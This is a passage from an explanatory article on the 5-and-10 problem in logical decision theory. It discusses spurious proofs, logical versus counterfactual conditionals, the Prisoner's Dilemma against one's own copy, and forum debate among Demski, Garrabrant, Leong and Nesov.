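| S proves the implication | only if S proves a payoff and doesn't prove that the agent rejects the action | no | yes, if S is sound and proves a payoff |
| its proof is much shorter than the opposing one | only if the lengths differ enough | no | yes, if S is sound and proves a payoff |

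### Whether anything went wrong

In a forum discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's example, one critic denies that the program makes a mistake. The critic argues that it was written to return 5 if any listed sentence with x > y has a proof, not to compute the better action, and that it returns 5 because one of those sentences has a proof. The derivation of the spurious proof offers some support for this view. In this universe the agent takes the $5 exactly when S proves that it will, and that condition involves no comparison of payoffs.

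This is a fair description of the code, but the complaint was about the design. The designer wanted a program that ends up with more money, and having it check for a proof that the $5 is worth more seems like a cautious way to achieve that. The designer also couldn't have avoided the trouble by asking for the action that maximizes the payoff function, because the problem supplies only two programs and doesn't include such a function.

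The same critic suggests recovering the correct payoffs by keeping only the pairs (x, y) that are true of both the original agent and a version with its outputs reversed. The original takes the $5, which makes every pair with x = 5 true, while the reversed agent takes the $10, which makes every pair with y = 10 true. Only (5, 10) is true of both. Each program takes the bill that the other rejects and so fixes that bill's payoff, which is also why the three requirements determine the payoff function. The method wouldn't work if the universe contained a twin running the original code, because the agent's reversed output would no longer match the twin's. The critic didn't know how far the idea would generalize.

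### A fault in one kind of "if"

Chris Leong traces the failure to a single design decision. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* applies a different logic to problems like this one. In a comment on that post, Leong wrote that spurious counterfactuals result from an attempt to "hack logical-if to substitute for counterfactual-if". On this view, the substitution's limits are unsurprising, though it can do a remarkable amount. Leong expected almost any other approach to avoid the problem. If so, a new formalism's success in avoiding it is little reason to trust that formalism with counterfactuals in general.

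The derivation for the two bills fits this diagnosis because its third line relies on an implication being true whenever its "if" part is false. Hickman's agent avoids this problem by proving equations about copies of itself instead. Eisenstat's example also fits, since it depends on an inference that is valid for the logical "if" but irrelevant to the counterfactual one.

The reply in the same discussion was that other kinds of "if" also fail. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the expected payoff given that one takes it, cannot assign a value to taking the $10 if the agent is certain of taking the $5. Causal decision theory chooses correctly between the two bills by supposing that the agent's action changes while its causes stay the same, but this describes a physically impossible event. Suppose that a demon searches for violations of physics and destroys the universe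 if it finds one. No violations occur, so the demon should make no difference to the choice, but it destroys the universe in every alternative that the agent imagines. Leong conceded that the problem was broader than he had realized, but he still thought it was hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

A small amount of uncertainty ensures that the value is defined, but not that it is sensible, as the cosmic-ray example showed. That example involves no material implication, so the fault Leong identified can't be the whole explanation.

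There was also a reason for using the logical "if" in the first place. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent holds fixed some probability p that the copy cooperates:

- Cooperating yields 2p.
- Defecting yields 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

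Defecting looks better by 1 whatever p is, so both defect and get 1. An agent that can prove both programs return the same action can derive "if I cooperate, I get 2" and "if I defect, I get 1", so it cooperates. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, the designer also doesn't need to find the agent's copies in the environment, because a search through all proofs will identify them. Anyone who gives up the logical "if" needs another way to take the copies into account. Many decision theorists would dispute that this is necessary, since they hold that defecting against one's copy is rational.

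### Something unexplained about choosing

From outside the problem, we can easily write down what each bill would have yielded. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because we describe the problem first and then consider different agents to put into it. By then we have already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes, which they call "most of the work". An agent inside the problem can't observe the function that relates its action to the payoff.

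Demski and Garrabrant argue that the puzzle remains even if there are no correct counterfactuals and agents just make them up, because intelligent agents do *something* when they make decisions. People have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who knows they will take it might have an absurd idea of what taking the $5 would involve, such as "I'd have to be blind!", but they still expect taking the $5 to turn out badly. The formal agent can have an equally absurd idea about the $10 and take the $5 because of it. Demski and Garrabrant infer that human decision-making does something that nobody yet understands.

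The comparison with people is suggestive, but it rests on introspection. People don't know their own source code, and an agent that doesn't know its code is safe from the spurious proof in the simple universe too. So people might succeed because they lack this knowledge, without having any better method of reasoning about alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant say they discuss agents that know their own actions because the case exposes a confusion about consequences in the simplest possible setting, which is a more modest claim than a forecast that machines will fail in this way. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the confusion matters because someone who can't define the best decision in theory is probably not ready to build heuristics for finding it in practice.

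A commenter under *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* doubted that there are any facts about which decision theory is the true one. In the commenter's view, agents and decisions are idealisations that do not appear in fundamental physics, and game theory represents them clearly as functions on a tree of possible moves. The paradoxes arise when someone adds a condition, such as a guarantee that the other player has predicted the choice, without noticing that it changes the tree. The reply was that expected utility theory is also an idealisation, but a very useful one, and that it is reasonable to look for the next useful piece of mathematics "to build into an AI". This reply defends the search for a better conditional without assuming that there is a single correct one.

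Another commenter in that discussion would drop such conditionals from decision-making. The agent would try to prove that it wins if a certain decision is provable, and would not derive consequences from decisions it doesn't make. Like the satisficer, this agent proves something only about the action it takes. It has a similar limitation, because it distinguishes only between winning and not winning. The commenter conceded that getting from this approach back to maximizing is harder and becomes "more like bargaining".

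### What the agent would be thinking

Nesov, commenting under *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, argued that the core of the problem doesn't depend on any particular formalism. Suppose the agent considers both bills in the ordinary way and takes the $10. The question is what reasoning would have led it to take the $5 in the world where it does so, and what the agent that takes the $10 should conclude from that reasoning.

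The arguments about the two bills differ in what can be inferred from the agent's choice. In the optimizer's inference, an agent that takes the $5 must have found that the $5 was worth more. In Eisenstat's universe, an agent that takes the $10 must have found a proof that it yields 10, which leads to the conclusion that arithmetic is inconsistent. Hickman's copies take their assigned bill without thinking, so they have no reasons from which to infer anything.

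When an agent imagines taking a different action, how much else it should imagine changing may depend on what it knows. *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* describes a game in which two players each choose A or B and get 10 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. The first player will in fact choose A. The physical situation is the same whatever the second player is told, but if the second player is told only that both will choose alike, imagining a choice of B means imagining that both choose B. If the second player is told only that the first will choose A, imagining a choice of B means imagining one A and one B.

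The original poster replied to Nesov that *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* wasn't about counterfactuals in this general sense. The post asked whether the agent could prove the line that Löb's theorem needs, and Nesov's question doesn't settle that. Nesov's question remains even for an agent that takes the $10, because that agent also needs some account of how it could have taken the $5.
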